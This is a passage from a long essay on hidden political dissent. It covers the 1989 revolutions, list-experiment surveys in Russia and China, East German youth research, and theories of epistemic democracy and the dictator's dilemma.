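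What happened after November also favours Lohmann, though less clearly than it might seem. The Monday demonstrations slowly died out even though protest had become safe. If danger were all that had kept people away, the crowds should have stayed large. Lohmann argues that everyone now knew what the government had been like, so people would have learned little from another march. But the marchers had also got much of what they wanted, which may also be why they stopped.

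### Did people think their own protest would matter?

When Opp and his co-authors surveyed 1,300 people in Leipzig in late 1990, many said they had believed that taking part in the protests would make a difference. The researchers concluded that an exaggerated sense of influence had helped bring people out. This contradicts Kuran's assumption that people ignore their own influence on the outcome because it is so small.

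Lohmann replied that no exaggeration is needed, using a group of ten people. The government falls if at least three of them protest, and its fall is worth 1 to each of them. Each person has a private cost of protesting, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and protests if that cost is below some cut-off, C. One person's protest is decisive if exactly two of the other nine also protest. Someone whose cost is exactly at the cut-off is indifferent, so

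36C²(1 − C)⁷ = C

The left side is the chance of being decisive. The equation has three solutions in the relevant range: 0, about 0.036 and about 0.282. In the first, nobody protests. In the second, each person protests with a probability of 3.6%, and the government falls less than once in two hundred times. In the third, the probability is 28.2%, and the government falls more often than not. What each of the ten people wants and stands to lose by protesting is the same in all three cases, and nobody misjudges anything. The outcome depends on what they expect one another to do, as in Kuran's model.

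Lohmann concedes that turnout in the hundreds of thousands is much harder to explain this way than the participation of ten people. Opp answered that his survey data are better evidence of what protesters really thought than a model with unrealistic assumptions. Lohmann's objection to the data is strong, however. The respondents knew that the revolution had succeeded, and they might have remembered their sense of influence very differently if it had failed.

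### Moscow, the party and the economy

The historian Stephen Kotkin points out in Princeton University's *Perspective on* (2009) that dissidents had been just as brave in 1979 and 1985, and that crowds had gathered in Eastern Europe before, without bringing down communism. This is a fair challenge to any explanation that starts with the crowds, because something else must have changed by 1989.

The most obvious change was in Moscow. At the end of 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that the Soviet Union would no longer guarantee the survival of its allied governments, although it had more than 600,000 troops in the region. When Poland's communist leader telephoned him in August 1989, Gorbachev ruled out another round of martial law. Garton Ash believes that under a different Soviet leader, East Germany could have survived for many more years, miserable and in debt. This is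 plausible, since Soviet troops had crushed a revolt there in 1953.

Soviet withdrawal can be part of Kuran's explanation, since it made dissent less dangerous and so lowered people's thresholds. If it were the whole explanation, governments that did not depend on Moscow should have survived. Romania's fell, even though Soviet troops had left the country in 1958 and Ceaușescu had long kept his distance from the Kremlin. But Romanians had also just watched every neighbouring ally of Moscow give way, so the case weakens the purely Soviet explanation but does not rule it out.

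Kotkin puts more weight on the rulers. In *Uncivil Society*, he and Gross study East Germany, Romania and Poland and argue that the communist establishment was bankrupt and collapsed in a political "bank run". By Kotkin's account, Romania had fewer than a thousand communists in the 1940s, but they were sure that history was on their side and were willing to kill for their cause. By the 1980s the communist establishments of Eastern Europe were enormous and controlled everything, but their members had lost that confidence. China's leaders still had the will to fight, and in June 1989 they crushed protests that had drawn a million people into Tiananmen Square.

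Garton Ash objects that a state, unlike a bank, can live with heavy debts for a long time. The comparison to a bank run also leaves out what the crowds were trying to do. People in a bank run only want their money, whereas the Czechs were trying to change their government through Civic Forum, a general strike and a candidate for president.

The order of events could help to decide between these accounts. If the establishment collapsed first, officials and police should have stopped obeying while the crowds were still small. If the crowds broke it, they should have refused later, and where the crowds were largest. The evidence from East Germany partly supports both accounts. Arrests fell as early as 25 September, and some soldiers and militiamen also refused orders early on. But the orders from Berlin were growing harsher at the time, and the local leaders in Dresden and Leipzig gave way only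 when they faced more people than they could control.

Officials can also hide their doubts from one another. A militiaman who privately sympathised with the marchers could not know how many of his comrades did too. The collapse of the establishment may therefore have been a second cascade alongside the one in the streets. To test this, historians would need dated records of what officials said among themselves and when each learned that others were refusing.

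Concealment extended to the top leadership, where Honecker hid the size of the foreign debt from most of his colleagues. When Krenz took over and asked for an honest report, he learned that the country was extremely dependent on Western credit. Planners had warned Honecker, so the information had reached someone with the power to act, but he ignored it.

Economic decline gave people reasons to be angry, but it was slow and had been under way for years, so it cannot explain why a thousand people marched in September and 70,000 in October. Foreign debt cannot have been essential either, because Romania had paid off its debt by 1989. Ceaușescu did this by exporting food and fuel while Romanians went cold and hungry, which suggests that hardship mattered more than debt.

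### Were people hiding anything?

The anthropologist Alexei Yurchak raised a more basic objection in *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2005), a study of the last Soviet generation. In his account, most of these people were neither believers nor secret opponents. They raised their hands for resolutions at youth meetings without thinking much about the content, because that was what a normal member did. Doing so left them free to get on with physics, music or their friends. Many sincerely valued equality and education, which the system also claimed to value, and few had imagined that the system could end. Its end astonished them, but they then found that they had been ready for it.

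If East Germans were like this, there was not much hidden opposition for a cascade to release. Some evidence fits this view. On 25 September the marchers in Leipzig sang the *Internationale*, the anthem of the socialist movement. *Oppositional Identities* finds that even the country's opposition groups partly shared its professed ideals, such as social justice and solidarity. Dale tells of a party official's son who had not been waiting for others to go first, but went to a demonstration out of curiosity. He joined in after seeing the police dogs and the exuberant crowd.

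Other evidence fits Kuran's account better. The tens of thousands who left in the summer had made up their minds before the large marches began, and the state's secret surveys had recorded falling loyalty among the young. Diaries and anonymous survey answers from before September 1989 are the best way to tell which account is right. They should show clear opposition that people kept out of their public statements if Kuran is right, but mostly indifference if Yurchak is, since on his account firm opposition appeared only as events unfolded.

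Both kinds of people were probably in the crowd. In the free election of March 1990, the conservative alliance that promised rapid unification won 48% of the vote, while the alliance that included the dissidents of the previous autumn won about 3%. Few people had marched for unification in September 1989. Whatever views of the old order East Germans had been hiding, many of them worked out what they wanted in its place only after they could discuss it.

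### Iran in 1979

The Iranian revolution surprised people at least as much as the revolutions of 1989. Kuran describes a CIA study from September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, that called Iran an island of stability. The Soviet Union backed the Shah until his last few weeks in power. In May 1978 his wife asked who this Khomeini was. That spring Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive, although he promised the opposite in public. As late as December his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

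The dissent that brought down the Shah responded to real faults, including corruption and a brutal secret police. The protesters agreed on little else. Liberals, Marxists and clerics had all marched, and some secular women had worn headscarves as a protest against the Shah. In March 1979, within weeks of the revolution, thousands of women demonstrated against Khomeini's call for compulsory veiling, but veiling later became compulsory. In 1988 the new state executed thousands of political prisoners, many of them from groups that had helped to overthrow the Shah.

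Iranians had exposed one government's errors and got another that punished people for pointing out its own. Most of Eastern Europe did better. Kotkin gives much of the credit to the prospect of joining the European Union, which pushed the new governments to build courts and protect civil liberties. Wiser dissenters don't explain the difference. Hidden dissent can reveal that a government is failing, but correcting the failure also takes working institutions.

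### Syria and Bangladesh in 2024

Governments now have far better tools for watching their citizens than the Stasi did, and some still fall without much warning. Sheikh Hasina won a fourth consecutive term as prime minister of Bangladesh in January 2024, in an election the main opposition party boycotted. Her government could intercept calls and messages through a national monitoring centre. In July students protested against a quota that reserved government jobs for the descendants of veterans. The police and the ruling party's supporters attacked them, and the government shut down the internet. A court then cut the quota sharply, but by then the protesters wanted Hasina out of office. On 5 August huge crowds marched on the capital, the army would not use force to stop them, and she fled to India. The United Nations human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have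 died.

Surveillance had detected her opponents, and many of them were in prison. As in Leipzig, it was hard to foresee how many others would join them and how soldiers would respond. The internet shutdown may also have hurt the government by alerting millions of people who had taken no part that something serious was happening.

In Syria, the cascade happened mainly in the army. Bashar al-Assad had survived thirteen years of civil war, and the Arab League had readmitted his government in 2023. Rebels began an offensive on 27 November 2024, took Aleppo within days and entered Damascus on 8 December. Many soldiers abandoned their posts with little or no fight. Assad's allies in Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah were busy or badly weakened, much as Moscow had been unwilling to act in 1989. The civil war had already shown how much Syrians hated Assad, but not how few of his own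 soldiers would still defend him.

These two cases show that a state can monitor its citizens closely in the 2020s and still misjudge what they, or its own soldiers, will do. They cannot show how often surveillance works, because when a government detects discontent early and arrests the right people, or quietly fixes the problem, there is no collapse to study.

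## How do researchers and rulers measure what people conceal?

Political scientists often use the list experiment, a survey method in which no respondent reveals their own view, to estimate how many people are hiding their opposition.

A pollster randomly divides respondents into two groups and shows each a short list. The lists are the same except that one has an extra, sensitive item. People say how many of the items they agree with, but not which ones. If the average count is 0.4 higher in the group with the longer list, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive item.

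Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin’s popularity real*, used the method in early 2015 to find out whether Russians supported Vladimir Putin as widely as they told pollsters. In January, one group saw the names of three other politicians and said how many of them they supported. The average was 1.11. The other group saw the same three names and Putin's, and its average was 1.92. Only chance had decided who saw which list, so the difference should be Putin's support:

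1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81, or 81%

When a survey asked people only how many names on a list they supported, the interviewer could not tell whether someone who answered "two" had counted Putin. Support for him estimated from these counts was five points lower than the 86% who said they supported him when asked directly. If nothing else affected the answers, that gap is the share of people who were pretending.

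### What can go wrong with a list

The method needs far more respondents than an ordinary poll. About 1,600 people took part in that survey, and the 95% confidence interval for the direct question ran from 85% to 88%. For the list it ran from 70% to 91%. The list estimate is less precise because it also picks up chance differences in how much the two groups like the other three politicians. If people's counts have a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error is

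1.96 × √(1/800 + 1/800) ≈ 0.10

or ten points either way. Cutting it to two points would take about 38,000 respondents. A five-point gap between the list and the direct question could easily be chance.

A list can also fail to protect people. Anyone who sees Putin's name and answers "none" has admitted to not supporting him. Survey researchers call this a floor effect, and a nervous respondent can avoid this admission by answering "one". PONARS Eurasia's *Is Putin's Popularity Real*, the researchers' own summary of the 2015 work, calculates the worst case. In January, 37% of the people who saw Putin listed with his contemporaries answered "one". If all of them were frightened opponents who supported nobody on the list, his support would fall to 44%. This case is very unlikely, because many people presumably liked Putin and none of the others.

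The same problem, called a ceiling effect, arises when every item on the list applies to someone. In a well-known American experiment, people said how many of several things would make them angry, and the sensitive item was a black family moving in next door. Someone angered by everything on the list could not give the true number without revealing their anger about the black family.

Artificial deflation is harder to spot. People tend to undercount when a list is longer, even if nothing on it is sensitive. For example, adding Putin's name may make the other politicians look worse by comparison, so some respondents leave out one they would otherwise have counted. The list then understates Putin's support, and the shortfall looks like concealment.

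As a placebo test, the researchers ran a list experiment on Fidel Castro, whom Russians had no reason to lie about. In March 2015, 60% of respondents supported him when asked directly, but only 51% did by the list. That gap was about as large as the one for Putin. A list of personal characteristics produced no gap, with both methods finding that 28% of respondents were over 55. Something about counting politicians seems to make the list estimates too low.

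### Putin and the war in Ukraine

The problem was much worse when Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) repeated the work between late 2020 and mid-2022 for *Is Putin's popularity (still) real*. By then Russian security services had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the state had arrested him when he returned to Russia. The table gives some results from both periods. A range in the last column means the researchers used more than one list or survey.

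| Survey | Person | Support, asked directly | Support, by list |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and March 2015 | Putin | 86–88% | 79–81% |
| March 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% |
| February and March 2021 | Navalny | 20–22% | 15–23% |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40–44% |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% |
| June 2021 | Leonid Brezhnev, Soviet leader | 61% | 39% |
| June 2021 | Pavel Grudinin, Communist candidate | 30% | 18% |
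| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 55–63% |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 23–40% |

In March 2021, support for Putin was about 20 points lower when measured with lists than when Russians were asked directly. This may not mean that a fifth of them were pretending to support him, because the gap for Castro was 22 points and hardly anyone in Russia feels pressure to praise Castro. In June 2022 the researchers tried two kinds of list. With a list of politicians, the gap was 21 points for Putin and 14 for Castro. With a list of statements such as "I am satisfied with my income level", it was 29 for Putin and 31 for Castro. Subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's leaves 7 points of possible concealment with the first list and −2 with the second, and both results are well within sampling error.

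Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some concealment. They write that without the placebo tests, they might have made very strong and possibly very wrong claims.

Supporting Navalny was dangerous, so the list experiment should have found more support for him than the direct question did, but the two results were about the same. If lists understate support for every politician, his real support must have been well above 22%. This could be true even if Putin's support was genuine, since more than a third of respondents in March 2021 did not say they supported Putin. The list experiments may therefore have missed hidden dissent among Navalny's supporters, where it was most likely.

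Another possible explanation is that careless answers push every estimate towards 50%. That would explain why support for Castro and Brezhnev fell, but it should also have raised support for Grudinin, which fell from 30% to 18%. The interviewers had also switched from paper to tablets since 2015, which may have affected the results, though nobody knows why it would.

On 4 April 2022, less than six weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Chapkovski and Schaub (2022) surveyed 3,000 Russians who did paid tasks online. *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* reports that 68% supported the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine when asked directly. The survey also used a list, asking respondents how many of the items they supported but not which ones. The list contained payments to poor families, same-sex marriage, state measures to prevent abortion and, for half the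 respondents, the actions of the armed forces in Ukraine. Comparing the two halves' average counts gave an estimate of 53% support for those actions. The published version, *Solid support or secret dissent*, gives 71% for the direct question and 61% for the list.

These gaps are no larger than some of Castro's, so on their own they are weak evidence of concealment. A comparison within the sample is more convincing. Among people who said they were unwilling to take risks, support fell from 66% to 46% when they answered by list. Among people more willing to take risks, it hardly changed. If long lists had made everyone undercount, the second group should have shown a gap too.

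Replying to readers, Chapkovski and Schaub agreed that a careful opponent of the war might still count it among the items they supported, so true support could be lower than the list estimate. List experiments can underestimate concealment if the most frightened people still hide their views, or overestimate it if respondents miscount and researchers take the error for fear.

Putin's approval has stayed high when pollsters ask about it directly. The Russian investigative outlet IStories (2024) reports that the Levada Center, the pollster Frye and colleagues had used, recorded 85–87% approval that year.

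### Trust and fear in China

More than 90% of Chinese people commonly tell pollsters that they trust the central government. In a face-to-face survey in 2012–13, the political scientist Wenfang Tang found that a list experiment lowered the figure by only 4 points. Later online studies found much larger gaps. In *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (2018), Robinson and Tannenberg estimated that 16 to 22% of respondents were hiding their views, depending on the question. Their published version, from 2019, reports a gap of 25 points for confidence in the central government. Li, Shi and Zhu found a gap of 28 points for trust in national leaders.

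Those last two figures come from *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022), which is based on a 2018 survey of 1,602 internet users. Trust in the central government fell from 90.4% when people were asked directly to 76.7% when they answered by list. Trust in local government fell only from 72.3% to 67%. Artificial deflation can't easily explain the difference between the two drops, because both list estimates used the same harmless items: neighbours, colleagues or schoolmates, drug users and the police. The gap between direct and list answers was widest, at 22.6 points, for the recent decision to let the president serve more than two terms. Among people who gave an opinion, 59.6% openly supported the change, but estimated support by list was about 37%.

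Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) found one of the largest gaps. About 94% of their respondents supported Xi Jinping when asked directly, but their list estimate was only 65–70%, according to Hickel's *Support for government in China*. The list responses also suggested that nearly 40% of people would stay away from a protest because they feared repression, though few gave that reason when asked directly. Even so, all these studies found that most Chinese people trusted or supported the central leadership.

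A political purge in Shanghai gave researchers another way to look for concealment. In September 2006 the Communist Party dismissed Chen Liangyu, its popular chief in the city, and accused him of corruption. Foreign newspapers mostly described his dismissal as part of a power struggle. A national survey happened to be under way, and interviewers questioned 119 people in Shanghai before the dismissal and 281 after it.

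Jiang and Yang (2013), in *Lying or Believing*, compared the two groups, using other provinces to account for nationwide changes. After the purge, people in Shanghai agreed more strongly with statements such as "Following the government can never be wrong", and expressed support rose by as much as 35% of a standard deviation. But they said they were less happy and had less faith in the independence of the courts. Jiang and Yang built a measure of actual support from these answers and a question about who had gained most in the past decade. This measure fell by 50 to 60% of a standard deviation.

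Happiness is a strange measure of support for a government, because someone could sincerely back the party and still be miserable about losing a capable local leader. The evidence that people felt pressure to profess support is stronger. After the purge, but not before it, people professed more support to older interviewers, whom they might have mistaken for officials. People whose indirect answers were unusually negative also tended to give unusually loyal direct ones. The study is good evidence that some people were pretending, but it can't establish how many.

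### Why do the estimates differ?

The gap between people's public and private answers depends on both how many people disagree and how many of those hide it. If only 5% of people oppose a policy, the gap can't exceed 5 points, however frightened they are. Chapkovski and Schaub found less concealment among older Russians, because more of them really supported the war. A small gap may therefore mean that people feel free to speak, or that few of them disagree.

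Results also depend on the question, as the Chinese findings for local government and the presidency show, and on the sample. In China, Robinson and Tannenberg found the most concealment among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents, and online surveys tend to reach more young people. Jiang and Yang similarly found it concentrated among wealthy, educated and frequent internet users, and among public employees. These people could find other accounts of events and had something to lose. The difference in samples may help explain why Tang's face-to-face survey found so little concealment, although people may also have been less willing to trust a list with an interviewer in the room. His survey and Nicholson and Huang's were also six years apart, with a change of leadership in between.

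People also conceal their views for reasons other than fear of the state. Nicholson and Huang found that people who carefully manage the impression they make were more likely to overstate their trust in the central government. In Russia, 87% of people who got most of their news from television openly supported the war, but in the list experiment their support was similar to everyone else's. Chapkovski and Schaub think these viewers were partly repeating what they took to be the normal opinion. *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a similar misjudgment of other people's views, in which participants rated themselves as more tolerant of opposition to a law than they believed others were.

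Some researchers doubt that concealment is widespread. *In Search of Self-Censorship (2021)* compares how often people in different countries decline to answer questions about their government. In many autocracies, though not in China, people decline no more often than in democracies, which suggests that the questions may not be very sensitive there. But refusing to answer can itself look disloyal, and a frightened person may find it safer to say "I support the government", so the study is weaker evidence against preference falsification than against people hiding their views by staying silent.

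Researchers also cannot judge the pressure on people from the arrests they see. Titova, Canen and colleagues (2025), in *Revealed and Concealed Repression*, estimate that repression in Russia was close to its maximum throughout 2020–2025, although much less of it was visible in the earlier years. Their method relies on polls about how Russians view opposition activists, so its accuracy depends on how honestly people answer.

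The evidence that many Russians falsely claim to support Putin is weak, but the evidence that some hid their opposition to the war is moderately good. The evidence of concealment in China is stronger, but the estimates vary too much to give a reliable number.

### How rulers find out

PONARS Eurasia points out that autocrats have more use for honest polls than democratic politicians do, because autocrats lack free elections and an open press. The Kremlin runs large surveys. According to China Leadership Monitor, the Chinese party has let researchers survey political attitudes since the 1980s, though it has tightened the limits on this research under Xi.

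Communist states also used informers and petitions. Informers hear what people say to their colleagues, which pollsters do not. But colleagues who suspect an informer become careful, and the informer may report what his handlers want to hear. Petitioners sign their names, so they are more likely to write about a leaking roof than about free elections. People petition officials only if they think it might help, so a fall in petitions can mean either that the state has fixed the problems or that people have given up.

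East Germany had something closer to modern polling. The Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig regularly asked young people how attached they felt to the state. *SIL Vergleichsuntersuchung 1988* (Heublein et al., 1988) compared students' answers from 1983 and 1988 on a six-point scale. The share who chose the top answer, "very strongly" attached, fell from 52% to 31%. The share who chose either of the top two answers fell from 87% to 74%, and almost nobody chose the bottom two in either year.

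The 74% is weak evidence of loyalty, since students had good reason to give a state institute a loyal answer. The fall is more informative. If students exaggerated their loyalty by about the same amount in both years, the fall reflects a real loss of loyalty. They might instead have felt the same as before and become more willing to admit their discontent, but that should have worried the government too, because it would mean people's thresholds for open opposition were falling.

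The institute took the change seriously. *Zur politisch-ideologischen Bewußtseinsentwicklung* (1987), a report on older pupils and apprentices, already described "regressive" ideological trends and criticised schools, the media and the official youth organisation for not always answering young people's questions. In the summer of 1988 the institute surveyed 1,900 young people. The Zentralinstitut für Jugendforschung's *Das staatsbürgerliche Bewußtsein der Jugendlichen* (1989) reports that most still identified with East Germany, but with growing reservations. They remained attached to the country as their home but increasingly disliked how the party used its power, and more of them were turning to West German media, church events and talks with friends.

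The report also warned that the attitudes of some young people were nearing a critical point, at which their behaviour might spontaneously tip in an anti-socialist direction. The warning gave no date and concerned only the young, but it described what happened in 1989 remarkably well. Fairly ordinary questionnaires had revealed the danger before the crowds appeared.

Few people could read such work. Even *Kunst und Kultur im Alltag der DDR-Jugend* (Felber, Günther and colleagues, 1988), a study of art and culture in young people's daily lives, is marked as official business and carries a copy number. This secrecy was useful to the government because published results would have shown doubters how many others shared their doubts, which can start a cascade.

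### A report for the Politburo

The findings eventually reached the leadership. In September 1989 Eberhard Aurich, who led the official youth organisation, and Gerd Schulz, who headed the party's youth department, met Egon Krenz to discuss why so many people were leaving the country. Krenz asked them for an analysis. With Wilfried Poßner, they wrote *Einschätzung der politischen Lage unter der Jugend der DDR* (Aurich, Poßner and Schulz, 1989), drawing on the Leipzig institute's studies and on hundreds of conversations between officials and young people.

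In their memo, the three men warned of a rapid loss of trust in the leadership. They reported that most young people rejected the official line, which blamed the West alone for the exodus, and wanted an honest discussion of the causes at home. But they put this after a long list of successes, including 105,271 extra tonnes of scrap metal. Although they were trying to tell their superiors the truth, they repeated the claim that 750,000 people had attended a youth rally. Aurich later put the real figure at 250,000. Looking back in 2019, he thought they had described the problems far too cautiously.

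Krenz showed a draft of the memo to Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, who feared that Honecker would use it against Krenz. The authors held it back, then sharpened it after the anniversary celebrations and sent it to Honecker on 9 October, the day of the large march in Leipzig. At the next day's meeting, Honecker called it the youth organisation's biggest attack on the party leadership since 1949 and demanded Schulz's dismissal. Krenz withdrew the memo. The Politburo formally noted it on 31 October, after Honecker's fall and nine days before the Wall opened, but never properly discussed it.

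East Germany's rulers had better information than the surprise of 1989 suggests. The surveys picked up the decline, but each official who passed the news up had reason to soften it, and Honecker treated it as an attack.

### Opinions that have changed

List experiments, surveys like the one in Shanghai, informers and secret polls can reveal a difference between what people say in public and what they say when they feel safer, but they all depend on people having a view to hide. PONARS Eurasia reported that most of Putin's support in 2015 was genuine, in the sense that people believed what they told the interviewer, but added that biased media might still have shaped that support.

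The Leipzig surveys recorded a change in attitudes because the institute repeated its questions over several years. Repeated surveys can show that opinions have changed, but not whether people learned something true, came to believe something false or got used to their situation. An AI that could read everyone's private opinions perfectly would face the same difficulty.

If years of schooling and television reduced private opposition to a harmful law to the level people already voiced in public, a list experiment would give the same figure as a direct question, and a researcher would correctly conclude that nobody was lying.

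## When does private dissent expose a government's errors and force it to correct them?

Private dissent can correct a government only if it meets three conditions. It has to track real failures, so that people are unhappier when policies go wrong than when they go right. It has to reach someone who could act on them. And it has to lead to action, either because the people in charge respond or because others force them to. The warning about young East Germans that reached Honecker in October 1989 tracked real failures, but he did not act on it.

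### Do people know where a policy hurts?

In the 1920s the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that public policy was too remote from ordinary life for citizens to judge it, and that their opinions would be ill-informed, selfish and easy to manipulate. The philosopher John Dewey replied, in lectures in 1926, that knowing how to solve a problem is different from knowing that there is one. A shoemaker may be the best judge of how to mend a shoe, but the person wearing it knows best that it pinches, and where.

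Dewey used this argument against government by experts. He thought that experts lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve as they become a separate class, and that even wise rulers stop being wise if the people they rule have no voice. He valued voting mainly because it made people consult and argue beforehand, which brought their troubles into the open. He wanted governments to treat policies as working hypotheses, watch their results closely and revise them.

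The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson built on Dewey in a 2006 article, *The Epistemology of Democracy*, which defends democracy on the basis of how well it finds things out. One of her examples concerns village groups that managed forests in India and Nepal, where women gathered most of the firewood but men made most of the rules. When the men closed a forest without consulting the women, who knew most about how villagers used it, the women had to walk much further for fuel or break the rules. Anderson has used similar reasoning to argue for democratic government in the workplace. CounterPunch's *Epistemic Democracy* (2020) notes that she could find no sign of such government in American corporations.

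A better-known epistemic argument leaves less room for dissent. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if many voters are each slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and make their mistakes independently, the majority is almost certain to be right. With 1,001 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. Anyone who still disagrees after the vote should therefore conclude that they were mistaken.

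*Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* criticises correctness-based accounts of democracy for treating lasting dissent as error, when it may clarify things that people don't yet understand. It adds that some philosophers, including Anderson, turned to Dewey for this reason. If a policy is an experiment, the vote only begins it, and dissenters may be the first to notice how it is going.

Festenstein's *Does Dewey have an epistemic argument for democracy* describes a broad coalition of theorists, including followers of Hannah Arendt and John Rawls, who object to judging politics by its success at finding the truth. Their objection has less force against Dewey if, as on one reading, he measured success by whether people were satisfied, on reflection, with the practical results. The villagers, for example, knew they had no firewood without needing a theory of the ideal forest.

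But Dewey and Anderson were defending dissent that people express. People find out through discussion whether their neighbours have the same trouble and what is causing it. A tenant who says nothing about the damp in her flat may blame her landlord for years, when the water is coming from a broken main under the street. Her unhappiness is still evidence that something is wrong, but weaker evidence than a conversation with her neighbours would have produced.

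### How dissent can mislead

People can resent a just reform. When American courts ordered schools in the South to admit black and white children together, many white parents were furious. They knew how they felt, but their anger didn't show that the policy had failed.

People can also accept an injustice. In 1959 Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections. The ballot was secret, so most of them presumably said what they thought. Dewey could reply that the state had asked the wrong people, since women were the ones harmed. But this assumes that people resent an arrangement that harms them, when they may have stopped wanting what they cannot have.

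Some harms can't be felt. For decades, drivers burned leaded petrol that damaged children's brains. Parents couldn't see the damage or trace it to exhaust fumes, so they had no reason to resent the policy that allowed it. Scientists discovered the harm through measurements.

Hidden dissent also arrives late. A government that welcomes complaints may hear about a closed clinic within a week, while one that punishes them may hear only years later, when a cascade of open dissent brings out everyone's grievances at once. Suppose a government has 20 policies, each either sound or faulty, which makes 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. The government's fall rules out at most one of them, the one in which all 20 are sound. Banners and chants rule out more, but the new ministers still have to work out most of what went wrong for themselves.

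### Why a crude signal can still be useful

A bad test can be worth having if every other test shares the same blind spot. Suppose that one policy in ten is failing in a way that the ruler's own statistics can't detect, because they measure the wrong things. The statistics look equally good for sound and failing policies, so they tell the ruler nothing about which is which. Suppose also that people privately resent 60% of the failing policies and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 policies, they resent 6 of the 10 failures and 27 of the 90 that work:

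6 ÷ (6 + 27) ≈ 18%

On these invented figures, a policy that people resent is nearly twice as likely to be failing as the average policy. Most resented policies are still sound, so resentment would justify investigating a policy but not repealing it.

Resentment is useful as an error signal because it doesn't depend on what the ruler chooses to measure. Condorcet's result also requires independent judgments. If all 1,001 voters copy their opinions from one newspaper, the majority is right only as often as the newspaper is. A ruler who controls the press, the courts and the statistics office may get the same mistake from all three. State media influence private opinion too, but people also form opinions from what they see at home and in hospitals.

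This reply works only where people lack better sources of independent evidence than silent resentment, such as a free press and fair elections. It also gives much stronger support for treating dissent as a reason to investigate than as a reason to overthrow a government, as Iran's experience after 1979 suggests.

### The dictator's dilemma

Rulers have trouble discovering hidden dissent because the fear that keeps people quiet also makes them applaud. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe, 1998) gives the example of the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he had done. Greek cities that held musical contests regularly sent him every available prize. When their delegates begged him to sing after dinner and applauded wildly, Nero announced that only the Greeks really listened to music.

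Wintrobe's dilemma is that the more people fear a ruler, the less he knows about what they think, so the more reason he has to feel insecure. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that repression hides discontent but questions whether it always makes the ruler less safe.

In their model, a ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both observe whether the public supports him, for example by cheering at a rally. People always cheer a popular ruler. They cheer an unpopular one with probability q, which rises with repression because frightened people pretend. If p is the chance that both sides gave beforehand to his being popular, then after the cheering

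chance that he is popular = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)q)

The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces. Mobilising is costly, but it guarantees that he survives. It costs less in a more repressive state, where the forces are already on the payroll. The opposition sees his decision and chooses whether to challenge him. A challenge succeeds only if he is unpopular and has not mobilised.

The table shows an example with invented numbers. Both sides initially think there is a 40% chance that the ruler is popular. Staying in power is worth 1 to him, and the opposition will challenge him if it thinks its chance of success is above 30%.

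| Repression | Chance that people cheer an unpopular ruler | Chance that a ruler they cheer is popular | Cost of mobilising | What happens after the cheering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 20% | 77% | 0.8 | He does not mobilise, and the opposition stays at home |
| Moderate | 50% | 57% | 0.5 | He does not mobilise, and the opposition challenges him |
| Heavy | 90% | 43% | 0.1 | He mobilises, and the opposition stays at home |

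Under moderate repression, mobilising would leave the ruler with a payoff of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Trusting the cheers gives him a 57% chance of survival, so he trusts them and falls 43% of the time. Gehlbach and colleagues compare this ruler to Ceaușescu, whose shock at the jeers in Bucharest is visible on the recording. Under heavy repression the ruler knows even less, but he is able to treat everyone as a possible enemy. Wintrobe's conclusion therefore doesn't hold at every level of repression, because a sufficiently repressive ruler can stay ignorant and survive.

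In this model, if people don't cheer, the ruler knows that he is unpopular, so he mobilises the police and survives. He can use what he learns about dissent only to decide when to call them out, not to become more popular by lowering the price of bread. Real rulers can do either, so better information about dissent may lead them to correct a policy or to aim their repression more accurately.

Partly competitive elections can also ease the dilemma. If an election is fair enough to be believable, the ruler's victory persuades the opposition not to challenge him, even though he sometimes wins by fraud.

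### What the ruler knows and what citizens know

In this model, the ruler and the opposition are equally ignorant, but a ruler who commissions secret polls can learn about discontent that citizens can't see in one another.

Suppose that 80 of a factory's 100 workers want the manager to leave, but each of them thinks hardly anyone agrees. A survey firm discovers the truth and tells only the manager. He may correct his behavior or dismiss the likely troublemakers, but the workers have no more power over him than before. If the firm instead sends the result to every worker in a sealed letter, each learns that 80 want him to leave, but not whether the others got the same letter. They may still be afraid to speak first. If the firm pins the result to the canteen wall and the workers read it together, each can see that the others know it too.

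The notice creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The manager can correct his mistake without common knowledge, but the workers may need it to make him do so.

If a ruler has made an honest mistake, learning about private dissent may be enough for it to correct the error. The hypothetical AI in charge of housing could learn that families missed their grandparents and old neighbours, and rehouse them together. If the AI already understood their unhappiness but judged that shorter commutes mattered more, the families could correct it only by acting together, but each family might think it was the only one that minded.

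### Why some autocrats allow criticism

A ruler depends on officials who may be corrupt or lazy and have reason to hide it from him. The economists Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argued in 2009 that this gives some dictators a reason to tolerate freer media, because journalists expose bad officials. A dictator with plenty of oil needs a competent administration less and has more to lose in a revolt, so he is more likely to suppress the press.

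China's government has allowed some investigative reporting on lower-level officials. *China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen 2014) uses a formal model to explain how this can help a government stay in power. Exposing bad officials improves how the country is run, but it may also show people that discontent is widespread and help them rise up together. Under some conditions, the government does best by allowing such reporting and adjusting the amount to the level of social tension.

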